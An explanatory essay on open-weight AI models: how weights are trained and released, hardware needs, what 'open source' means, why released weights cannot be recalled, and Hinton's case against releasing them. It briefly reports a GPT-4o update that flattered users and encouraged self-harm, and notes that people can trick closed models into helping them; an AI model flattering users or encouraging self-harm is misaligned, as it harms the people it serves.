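# Open Weights, Open Code and Who Controls AI

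## What is released: code, weights and training data

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can run by downloading its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Most people encounter large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as closed models, whose developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access. Meta helped popularise open weights when it released its Llama model in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek brought them new attention in early 2025. By July 2026, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, OpenAI and Google had open-weight families but offered their most capable systems only through controlled services. That month another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published the weights of Kimi K3, which generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and below Anthropic's Claude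 Fable 5 on Moonshot's benchmarks.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should release their models openly. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, opposes releasing the weights of large models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to companies or governments being able to decide who may use a model and for what. Others want tests before any release, or argue that weights without code and data should not be called "open". Each position assumes something about what people have after a release and what they can do with it. That depends on whether the developer published code, weights, training data or some mix of these.

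### How training produces weights

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. A toy version needs only one. Suppose a program reads a number, multiplies it by a weight w and prints the result. With w = 1.6, the program roughly converts miles to kilometres. With w = 0.45, the same program converts pounds to kilograms. The code doesn't mention miles or pounds, so someone reading it can't tell which conversion it does without knowing w.

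Nobody has to pick w by hand. A second program, the training code, can find it from examples. Say the examples pair 2 miles with 3.2 kilometres, and w starts at 1. The training code follows one rule, in which x is the input and y the right answer:

new w = w + 0.2 × (y − w × x)

On the first pass the model outputs 2, which is 1.2 too low, so w rises by 0.24 to 1.24. On the second pass the output is 2.48, which is 0.72 too low, so w rises to 1.384. Each pass closes two fifths of the remaining gap between w and 1.6, where w settles. If the data are pairs of pounds and kilograms instead, the same training code produces a w of 0.45. Producing a weight therefore takes training code, data and enough computing power to make the passes.

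A person who receives only w = 1.6 and the multiplying program can convert any distance immediately. They cannot work out from 1.6 what the training examples were, or whether there were three or three million. But they can adjust the number. For example, a sailor who needs nautical miles (1.85 kilometres) can start from 1.6 and run a few passes on a few new examples. This is called fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small amount of new data to change its behaviour. It saves only a couple of passes in the toy example, but in a large model it saves nearly all the computation needed to train from scratch.

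Real training follows the same pattern with billions or trillions of weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training stages of a model with about 379 billion weights. Each stage started from the weights produced by the one before. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and the training code adjusts the weights in response to its errors. The team used 15.1 trillion tokens for this stage. Mid-training continued the same process on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including much longer documents. For post-training, the team made five specialist versions for work such as search and tool use. Each specialist attempted tasks, an automatic checker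 scored the results, and the training code adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The team then merged the five into one model and trained it on demonstrations.

### How weights produce answers

A program called inference code generates answers from a trained model. It converts the user's text into tokens, then uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Kimi K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens. The program picks a high-scoring token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

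The program that runs a model can be quite general. vLLM, a widely used one that anyone can download, runs many different models. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a single command, a few lines long, that loads K3 and starts answering requests. If the operator puts another model's name in the command, vLLM runs a different chatbot. The generality has limits, since K3 has an unusual design and vLLM's engineers had to rework parts of their software to run it, but that work added no knowledge to the model.

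With a closed model, the developer or a partner company runs both the program and the weights. The user sends text and gets text back. The operator sees each request and can refuse it, log it or close the account. It can also alter or retire the model without anyone else's consent. A customer can fine-tune the model only if the operator sells that as a service, and even then does not get the resulting weights. Open-weight models often reach people through a service too. On the day Moonshot posted K3's weights, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven hosting providers already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price. But a dissatisfied customer of an open-weight model can switch to another provider, or buy the hardware and run the model themselves.

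### What each kind of release allows

Current releases cover most of the possible combinations of code, weights and training data. vLLM is code for running models and doesn't include a model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit in Seattle, publishes its training code as a separate library, *OLMo-core*, without weights or training data. In October 2026, Ai2 announced a redesigned version of the library for training very large models.

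Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a weights release. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card offers the weights and a code repository, and lists no training data. Open Source For You reported that, around the launch, Moonshot also released MoonEP, a library that spreads the training or running of such models over many chips, and two companion codebases. Diogenes's *Kimi K3*, an outside inventory of the release, counted six engineering repositories in all. Those described are mostly components, such as fast routines for one part of the calculation or the sealed-off computing environments in which the model practised tasks. They bring K3 part of the way towards "weights plus training code" but don't supply the full recipe.

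A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and either its training data or a detailed account of that data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's final and intermediate weights, the exact mix of text used in training, the larger pool of 9 trillion tokens behind the main training stage, the code for filtering data and for training, and the training logs. The *K2-Horizon* release is newer and larger, with six models, 380 intermediate checkpoints and 21.6 terabytes of data. It omits the data from its later stages, but the team published the programs that generate that data.

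| What the developer publishes | Current example | Can run the model | Can fine-tune it | Can rebuild it | Can see what it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code only | vLLM without a model | No | No | No | No |
| Training code only | OLMo-core taken alone | No | No | No | No |
| Weights | Kimi K3 | Yes, with enough memory | Yes | No | No |
| Weights plus training code | No clean example; Kimi K3 comes part of the way | Yes | Yes, with the developer's own tools | No | No |
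| Fully open | Olmo 3, K2-Horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes, at great cost | Yes |

For anyone who wants to use a model, the weights are the main thing they need, because general programs for running and fine-tuning models are already free to download. This is why the first two columns change from "no" to "yes" at the third row and stay there. The last two columns change only when the training data is released. A well-funded group can use the training code without the data to train its own model, but it will be a different model, just as the toy's training code gives 0.45 when the examples are pounds.

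Rebuilding a model from scratch costs far more than training it further from existing weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger and colleagues, Ai2, 2025) reports that its 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with roughly 47 days for pre-training and mid-training and 9 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million for one run of a recipe already worked out, excluding the research that led to it. For the follow-up model, Olmo 3.1 Think, Ai2 resumed the last stage of training for another 21 days on 224 chips, which at the same price cost about $226,000, or 8% of the original cost. Most fine-tuning by outsiders costs much less than that.

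The last column matters more to researchers than to ordinary users. A researcher with Olmo's data can trace part of the model's reasoning back to the documents it trained on, or check whether test questions were already in the training text. Outsiders can only guess at both for K3.

### File sizes and hardware

Anyone can in principle download K3, but whether the download is useful depends on its size. At the usual precision of 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes. Storing them at 4 bits each reduces the total to 1.4 terabytes but makes the numbers less precise, since 4 bits can distinguish only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Moonshot used the coarser numbers in the later stages of K3's training so that the model would learn to work with them.

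The actual file is larger than 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured it at 1.56 terabytes. According to Runpod, another cloud company, the file is larger because only the largest group of weights is in 4-bit form and the rest stay at 16 bits, for an average of about 4.49 bits per weight. The 5.6-terabyte figure is hypothetical, since there is no 16-bit edition of K3.

A hard disk of that size is cheap, but for the model to answer at a useful speed, the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the processors. K3's design reduces the calculation required but not the memory. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the weights form many separate blocks, called experts, and the program uses only a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 out of 896, which together with the shared parts come to 104 billion weights. The next token may need a different 16, so all 2.8 trillion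 weights must stay in fast memory.

A high-end server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2,304 gigabytes of memory by Spheron's count, enough for K3 and its working data. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 too few for K3, so vLLM gives 16 as the minimum for that chip. Hyperstack got K3 running on 32 of the still older H100s, at a rental price of $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. One such installation can serve many people at once, so a company or a university could justify the expense, but hardly any individual could. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants* cites analysts who expect few users of any kind to run K3 on their own machines.

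Other open-weight models are hundreds of times smaller. The K2-Horizon model labelled 7B has about 9 billion weights in total, which take up 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit edition is also available and should need about 4.5 gigabytes, which fits comfortably in an ordinary laptop's memory. The smallest model in the family, at 2.2 gigabytes, is for phones. These models are much weaker than K3, but their owners can run them without an internet connection or a supplier. People arguing about "open weights" may mean either kind of model, although the two offer users very different things.

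### What "open source" means

People often call models like K3 "open source", a term that has a stricter meaning in software. Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Customers who buy only the binary get a working program that they cannot easily inspect or change. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) traces the alternative, releasing the source code, to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose founders held that users have a right to run, study and modify a program and to pass on copies, whether modified or not. Developers around the Netscape browser and the Linux operating system coined the name "open source" in the late 1990s.

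The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition of open source that most of the software world uses and approves licences that meet it. The definition requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Approved licences fall into two broad types. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, let people do almost anything with the software if they keep the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source on the same terms. Neither type restricts who may use the software or for what purpose.

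In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. A system qualifies if people may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and if they receive three things that make those freedoms practical: the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". A developer who describes only the weights as open source must meet the same conditions.

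The definition does not require developers to share all their training data, as BigDATAwire (2024) pointed out when it was released, but popular accounts, including Young's, tend to be unclear about this. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share any data they may lawfully pass on. If data is public, or available from a third party, perhaps for a fee, they must say where to get it. If nobody may share the data, as with medical records, they must describe it in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Volunteers who tested the definition found that Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia passed, while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed because of missing components, unsuitable legal terms or both. They judged that a few others, including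 BLOOM and Falcon, would probably pass if their licences changed.

A licence alone can stop a release from counting as open source, because the first of the freedoms is to use the system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". The Kimi K3 License, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page, allows free use, copying, modification and sale, much like the MIT licence, but adds two conditions. A business that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

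The first exception alone fails the test, because a hosting provider above the $20 million threshold has to ask permission. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" and estimates that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot's previous model, K2, had only the display rule. Moonshot does not claim to pass the test, and Willison credits the company with using "open weight" throughout its own materials. The K2 Team, by comparison, released its models under Apache 2.0, which has no such limits.

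The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that people be free to use a model for any purpose. A licence that forbids using the model to build weapons therefore fails the definition for the same reason as one that forbids competing with the developer: both let the developer decide which uses are acceptable. The definition contains no safety requirements, and the Initiative treats safety as a separate issue, to be addressed partly through government regulation.

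### Why a model has no exact source code

The Open Source Initiative had to write a new definition because the old one depends on source code, and it is hard to say what the source code of a trained model would be. Hinton made the underlying point in December 2024, in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, published by the Nobel Prize organisation. He said that these systems, which people sometimes refer to as computer programs, are "not computer programs at all." Someone writes a program that tells a neural network how to learn. The network then extracts structure from data, and the resulting system is "not something that anybody programmed."

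Each part of a release resembles source code only in some respects. People wrote the training code and can read it, but nobody can learn from Olmo's training code how the model will answer a question about tax. That answer depends heavily on the training data. Yet a developer who dislikes the answer will seldom edit the data and retrain the model, which for Olmo would mean spending the $2.75 million again. Developers usually fine-tune the model instead, which changes the weights, and nobody can read those as they would read a program.

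Weights resemble a software binary, and training data and code resemble its source, in that a machine produced the weights from those inputs and the result is opaque. But programmers fix a binary by going back to the source, whereas model developers routinely continue from the weights they have, as the K2 Team did at each stage and Ai2 did for Olmo 3.1. Compilation is also easier to repeat than training. Anyone can reliably rebuild the core of Linux from its source code, while even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training process reliably, according to the Open Source Initiative. When the organisation began its work on AI, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for modifying an AI system was. It ended up requiring parameters, code and data information together, whereas for software it had required only the source.

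## Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer can switch off a closed model but not a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, which runs without any further contact with the developer. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already had.

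Developers who regretted releasing a model have tried several remedies. Some reduce how many people use the model, but in each case described here it stayed available.

### Deleting the original file

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down a few hours later. In a post on X, reproduced by FavTutor, the team apologised for missing a required toxicity test, which measures a model's tendency to produce harmful or abusive text. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. A dangerous model would have spread in the same way, though nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was dangerous.

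Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from the company Runway, became public in 2022. Its training data included images of child sexual abuse, and people were using the model to make more. At the end of August 2024, IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reported that the model's original page was gone from Hugging Face, where the model had been downloaded over 6 million times in the previous month. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred questions to Runway, which did not answer.

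By 7 September another account had put the same model back on Hugging Face. The account's *SD v1.5* page showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. These counts cover roughly the latest month and include repeated and automated downloads, so the number of people who downloaded the model is much smaller. Still, the replacement page kept a large part of the original's traffic.

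Microsoft has since withdrawn two more releases. In August 2025 it published VibeVoice, which generates long recordings of realistic speech. On 5 September, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page said the company had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech-generating code. Microsoft also removed the weights of the larger of two speech models. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page now offers both the code and those weights, with the weights taken from a copy that another user uploaded on 4 September.

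The second case is Mage-Flow, an image generator whose weights Microsoft (2026) released on 22 July 2026 and later removed from Hugging Face. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg offers an unmodified copy downloaded at the end of that month. M-vdBerg promises to delete it if anyone with rights to the model asks, but the promise covers only that copy.

### The chance that every copy disappears

Suppose 1,000 people hold copies of a model, and each independently deletes theirs with a probability of 99%. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

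0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043, or about 0.004%

If 1,000 people hold copies of a model and each has a 99% chance of deleting theirs, ten copies survive on average. Even one is enough to spread the model again, because a copy of a copy works as well as the original. For a 50% chance that every copy is deleted, each holder would need to be about 99.93% likely to delete theirs. With only ten holders, a 99% likelihood would give a 90% chance. A developer therefore has some hope of recalling a model in the first minutes after release, but a few hours was already too long for WizardLM-2.

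The independence assumption ignores the possibility that holders act together. If all 1,000 copies sat on one company's servers, and that company had a 99% chance of obeying an order to delete them, the chance of complete removal would be 99%. Real copies are partly like this, since many people rely on a few large sites. But the assumption can also make removal look too easy. Suppose 990 of the holders are certain to delete their copies and the other ten are certain to refuse. The average deletion rate is still 99%, but the chance of removing every copy is zero. This second case is closer to what happened with VibeVoice and Mage-Flow, where people kept copies because they wanted the models to remain available.

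The calculation also fixes the number of copies at 1,000, but news of a withdrawal gives people a reason to make more. However, a surviving copy may sit on a forgotten disk where nobody can get it. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* shows how a model can become unavailable even if copies survive. The site turns models with permissive licences into torrents, files that users download in pieces from one another's computers, and advertises them as links that "can never be taken down". In 2026 its front page listed a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model with one person sharing it. If that person disconnects and Hugging Face deletes its own copy, the link stops working. Smaller models are less vulnerable. A 91-megabyte model on the same page had seven people sharing it and would fit on a phone.

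### Takedown notices

Meta had the strongest legal position of any developer in these cases, because it had never offered its first LLaMA model to the public. In February 2023 it invited researchers to apply for the weights under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of them on the anonymous message board 4chan, as Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in Andrew Ng's newsletter, users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for its removal.

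US copyright law lets owners send a website a takedown notice asking it to remove material that infringes their rights. GitHub received Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) on 20 March. GitHub users can copy one another's projects with a click, and GitHub applied the notice to 403 related copies at once. But the notice affected only that website. A torrent has no central host to receive a notice, and the people sharing it may live in many countries.

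The owner also has to find the copies first. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks for complaints to be "as specific as possible". Sometimes it is unclear who the owner is. When Hugging Face received an earlier takedown request against Stable Diffusion 1.5, it did not know what agreement, if any, Runway had with Stability AI, the company that paid for the model's training. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread shows that the site marked the model as disputed and asked both companies to comment in public. The request was later reversed. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since a training program, not a person, produced them.

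Takedown notices face a more basic obstacle when weights were released deliberately under an open licence, because the sender must claim that a copy is unauthorised and the licence authorised copying in advance.

### Revoking the licence

A developer cannot withdraw the permission granted by the Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many open-weight models. Section 2 of the licence, as reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), gives every recipient a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license" to reproduce the work, modify it and distribute the results. Two of the three WizardLM-2 models carried this licence, according to the release post on Hugging Face, so the people who re-uploaded those two already had permission from Microsoft's team.

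The licence is "irrevocable" only within limits. It covers any patents the developer holds on the work, but a user who sues someone for patent infringement over the work loses those patent rights. People who pass on copies must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. A developer could pursue someone who ignored these conditions, but that person could usually comply by adding a text file. The developer can release its next model under stricter terms, but the old model's terms stay the same.

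The MIT licence, which Microsoft used for VibeVoice and Mage-Flow, is much shorter than Apache's and does not contain the word "irrevocable". AEmotion Studio says the licence "remains in force" on the weights Microsoft withdrew. Most developers read it that way too, though its wording gives them less certainty than Apache's does. Some custom licences let the developer end a user's permission if the user breaks the terms. That gives the developer some power over a company with a reputation and a legal department, but very little over an anonymous person who already intends to break the law.

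### Pursuing the sites and hosting providers

Most people get models from a few well-known sites, so persuading those sites to drop a model should reduce its use even if copies survive elsewhere. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who found abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data, proposed this in December 2023. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes him as saying, "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download."

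The proposal works only if the sites agree to it. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from its original page, IEEE Spectrum found it still on Civitai, another site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of modified versions. A Civitai spokesperson said the company would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. The download figures show that Hugging Face kept hosting the replacement page for at least another year.

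Hosting providers are easier to find than people with private copies, because they need customers. They can also put a model online before its developer withdraws it, as OctoAI did with Microsoft's WizardLM-2. After the withdrawal, OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* still invited readers to try the model, listed as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI explained that it wanted a general name because it expected to replace the model with better variants, but someone searching its catalogue for "WizardLM" would have missed it.

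### Tracing altered copies

Rebecca Portnoff, head of data science at the child-safety organisation Thorn, suggested to O'Brien and Hadero that sites could track misused models using hashes, as they already do with abuse images. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, so a site can compare each upload's hash against a list of banned hashes without examining the file's contents. This would catch M-vdBerg's unmodified copy of Mage-Flow immediately.

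Changing even one weight, though, produces a completely different hash, so the list of hashes misses altered copies even when their makers aren't hiding anything. People change weights for ordinary reasons, most often to compress the model to fewer bits per weight so that it fits on a cheaper machine. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* page, for example, offers the model in several number formats for use with a popular image-making program. Hugging Face (2026) counted 1.79 million downloads in 30 days for the compressed version of one recent model, not including downloads of the original.

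A more promising method compares the weights themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes them only a little, so a modified model still resembles its parent, and a statistical test can show with little computation whether two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues explain that this is difficult to do for a whole site. Mapping the family tree of the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models a day. Existing methods also do not handle models made by averaging the weights of several parents. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is even harder to trace because the new model may have a different design and none of the original weights.

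Developers can try to make copies identifiable by building a watermark, a hidden pattern or unusual behaviour, into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable, even when the user is not trying to remove them. Checking for a watermark also requires access to the suspect model, so watermarks may help a site police its own uploads, but they cannot reveal a copy on someone's home computer.

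### Issuing a corrected version

Published code cannot be recalled either. Volunteers restored the VibeVoice code from their own copy, just as others restored the weights. Software developers can usually cope with this by publishing a fix that people want. Suppose a web browser has a flaw that lets thieves read saved passwords. The flawed version will remain on some disks indefinitely, but most users will install the fix because their own passwords are at risk. Some will be slow to install it, but the old version will gradually stop mattering.

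Suppose a developer learns that its model gives effective help with fraud, and publishes a version that refuses. Honest users may well switch, but that does not reduce fraud. Fraudsters have no reason to install the safer version, because they want the help it refuses to give. Their victims would like them to update but cannot make them do so.

Users want a faulty release fixed when the fault harms them, and this can be true of both code and weights. If a model writes insecure programs or gives wrong medical advice, its users have good reason to want a better one. But a criminal would not accept a safer version of a password-cracking program, and a fraudster would not accept a safer model. A capable language model is unusual because honest and dishonest people use the same file, so the developer cannot count on dishonest users to adopt a repair made for honest ones.

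Updating a modified copy is also usually harder with model weights than with ordinary software. A programmer with a customised browser can often paste in the few corrected lines, but a company that fine-tuned the old weights usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new ones, because the correction may be spread over billions of numbers. Some honest users will therefore put off updating as well.

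Stable Diffusion is the best-documented example. Stability AI trained later versions on filtered images, which made them much less able to produce harmful pictures. The Stanford researchers found in 2023 that the older version was still "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Its popularity shows that people kept an old model because of what the developer had taken out of the new one, though it does not measure abuse, since much of that imagery would have been legal pornography. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero, "We can't take that back," pointing out that the model was already on many people's machines.

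### How size and age limit the problem

Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on a home computer, but the largest language models do not, and for those models access to hardware matters more than having a copy of the weights. Few users can afford to run Kimi K3 themselves, so most depend on a hosting provider. A provider can cut off a customer or drop the model, and governments can regulate providers even though they cannot retrieve the weights. The developer may also keep some influence. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give weights away and make customers dependent on the related services they sell.

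This protection weakens as compression improves. In July 2026 Hugging Face highlighted a 27-billion-weight model stored at 1.125 bits per weight, which it said kept about 90% of the full-precision model's intelligence. At that rate the weights take up 3.8 gigabytes instead of 54. The same compression would still leave K3 at roughly 390 gigabytes, far too large for a laptop, and nobody has shown that K3 would work well at that size. A well-funded criminal group or a government could in any case rent or buy the hardware to run the full model.

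Age also reduces some of the risk. People move to better models, and downloads from the replacement Stable Diffusion page fell by 37% between April and November 2025. ZXC172 describes another re-upload, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, as an archive of a model several generations out of date. An old language model adds little danger once newer ones can do everything it can, and defences against it have had time to improve. But an old model keeps its abilities. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can still make the same abusive images as in 2022, and better image generators don't reduce the harm to the people those images depict.

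Both sides of the open-weights debate accept that a release is permanent. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open weights whose signatories include Meta and Microsoft, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in reply that they "cannot be withdrawn", and gave this as one reason open models may carry more risk than closed ones. The letter's supporters want customers to be able to keep what they build on a model without being tied to one supplier. Access to a closed model can end overnight. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* recounts how Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026 after a US government order. Nobody can do the same to a downloaded model, which guarantees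 that people who depend on it can keep it but worries those concerned about misuse.

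## Hinton's case against releasing weights

Geoffrey Hinton objects to open weights mainly because they help people who want to do harm but can't afford to train a model themselves. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, he said AI would soon make it fairly easy to design a virus like Covid, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos", and that this "gets much easier if you release the weights of a large model". Such a person could then fine-tune the model. Hinton called releasing these weights "crazy".

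Put together from this and other interviews, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training a large model costs so much that most people who would misuse one cannot make their own.
2. Someone who has the weights of such a model does not have to pay that cost.
3. Fine-tuning the model for a harmful purpose is cheap.
4. Therefore, developers should not release the weights of large models.

Ai2's computing for Olmo 3 cost about $2.75 million for the original training and $226,000 for the follow-up. A criminal group with $300,000 could have paid for the follow-up but not for the original training, and only someone with the weights can do the follow-up. The most capable models cost far more to train than Olmo 3, so the gap between the two costs is wider for them.

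The group would also have to rent hardware to run its model. For a model as large as Kimi K3, this would cost about $1,500 a day at Hyperstack's price.

If T is the cost of training, F the cost of fine-tuning and R the cost of running the result, then an outsider who wants a harmful model pays:

without the weights: T + F + R

with the weights: F + R

If a developer publishes only the training code, outsiders save some programming time but still have to pay for the computing needed to train a model. Hinton's argument therefore applies to weights and is not a reason to keep code secret.

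Each premise has limits. Governments can afford to train their own models, so closed weights don't stop them from building dangerous ones. Some outsiders can also avoid the cost of training by stealing weights or tricking a closed model into helping them. Fine-tuning takes little data and computing when it redirects skills a model already has, such as writing code, but teaching a model something it never learned can take much more.

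The conclusion also depends on the premise that the harm these extra users do outweighs what everyone else gains from the release. Most of the disagreement with Hinton is about this premise.

### From "open source" to "weights"

Hinton sometimes spoke of open source instead of weights. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, he told reporters after a lecture at the University of Cambridge that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI. Tech Monitor, which quoted the remark, took "open source" to mean that the code would be freely available. The same article described the leak of Meta's LLaMA as a source code leak, although the torrent that alarmed people contained the weights.

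At a Toronto conference held by the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, on 9 February 2024, Hinton compared the open-sourcing of large models to being able to "buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. He added, "Bad actors can then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things." Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) reported the remarks the same day in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*.

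The article's headline calls this a demand to ban open-source models, and its text says Hinton urged regulators to close off the models' "source code". Both phrases are the journalists'. Hinton's words fit weights much better, since nobody can fine-tune a model with only its source code. A regulator who followed the article literally would hide the training programs and leave the weights, the dangerous part of the release, online.

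By the Nobel interview ten months later, Hinton was using the word "weights". He returned to the subject in a CBS interview in April 2025. Techmeme's *Geoffrey Hinton fears AI companies are under-investing in safety research* (2025) summarised one of his complaints as companies "sharing model weights while pushing for less regulation".

Hinton used "open source" for the release of whole models in 2023 and early 2024, and later referred specifically to the weights. This made his meaning clearer but didn't change what he objected to. He doesn't say in any of these remarks that publishing code would be acceptable.

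Hinton does explain why code and weights differ. In October 2025 he told the comedian Jon Stewart that people write programs for neural networks only to set the rules for adjusting the strengths of the connections. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he described such a program as fairly simple and without "all sorts of knowledge about the world". The knowledge ends up in the connection strengths, or weights. Hinton was explaining how networks learn, not discussing what companies should publish. It follows from what he says that his argument against releasing weights does not apply to code, but this is an inference.

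### Nuclear weapons and fissile material

In his RadioShack remark, Hinton compares a released model to a finished weapon. This overstates the danger, because someone who downloads a model still has to fine-tune it, run it and carry out whatever their plan requires.

Commentators also credit Hinton with a more careful comparison of weights to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. The source of this comparison is less certain. It may be Theories of Everything's *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation*, a long interview from January 2025, though the episode's description does not mention the remark.

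The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades. Few countries have the weapons, partly because making fissile material requires large, expensive plants and governments guard it closely. In Hinton's comparison, research papers and training code correspond to the published physics, and weights correspond to the fissile material. Someone who obtains the weights or the fissile material skips the most expensive step.

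Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, cited the same feature of nuclear policy when she shared a stage with Hinton and Andrew Ng in August 2026. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Li pointed out that publications in nuclear physics are generally open while governments tightly control uranium. She was arguing against treating "open" and "closed" as the only two choices. The comparison also describes Hinton's position fairly well, if he would allow developers to publish their code and papers.

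Lawrence Lessig reached a similar view despite having founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing creative work freely, and served on the board of the Free Software Foundation. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compares an open-weight model to "a bomb that you're making available for free", perhaps with no way to defuse it.

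The comparison with fissile material fails in several ways. Fissile material is scarce, a bomb uses it up, and inspectors can weigh what is left in the store. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost without removing the original, so there may be nothing missing to notice.

Hinton could reply that this makes releasing weights worse than selling uranium. A government can sometimes recover stolen uranium, but nobody can collect every copy of a popular model. If weights can be controlled only before release, the decision to release them deserves more caution than a single sale of nuclear material.

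That is a good reply about the stakes, but easy copying also makes his policy harder to carry out. A country that refuses to sell uranium reduces the world's supply a little, even if others keep selling. A developer that withholds its weights achieves much less if a competitor publishes an equally capable model, because that one release can supply everyone.

The more serious difference is in civil uses. Hardly anyone outside governments and a few research reactors needs weapons-grade uranium, so banning private sales does the public almost no harm. But people download open-weight models millions of times a month, mostly for ordinary work. The models also help defenders. For example, a hospital can use one to look for security flaws in its own software without sending that software to an outside company.

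Hinton's best answer is that most of these users don't need the weights of the strongest models. They could pay for a closed model or run a weaker open one, and would lose only the combination of top ability and full control. That loss matters to some of them, but it is much smaller than losing AI altogether.

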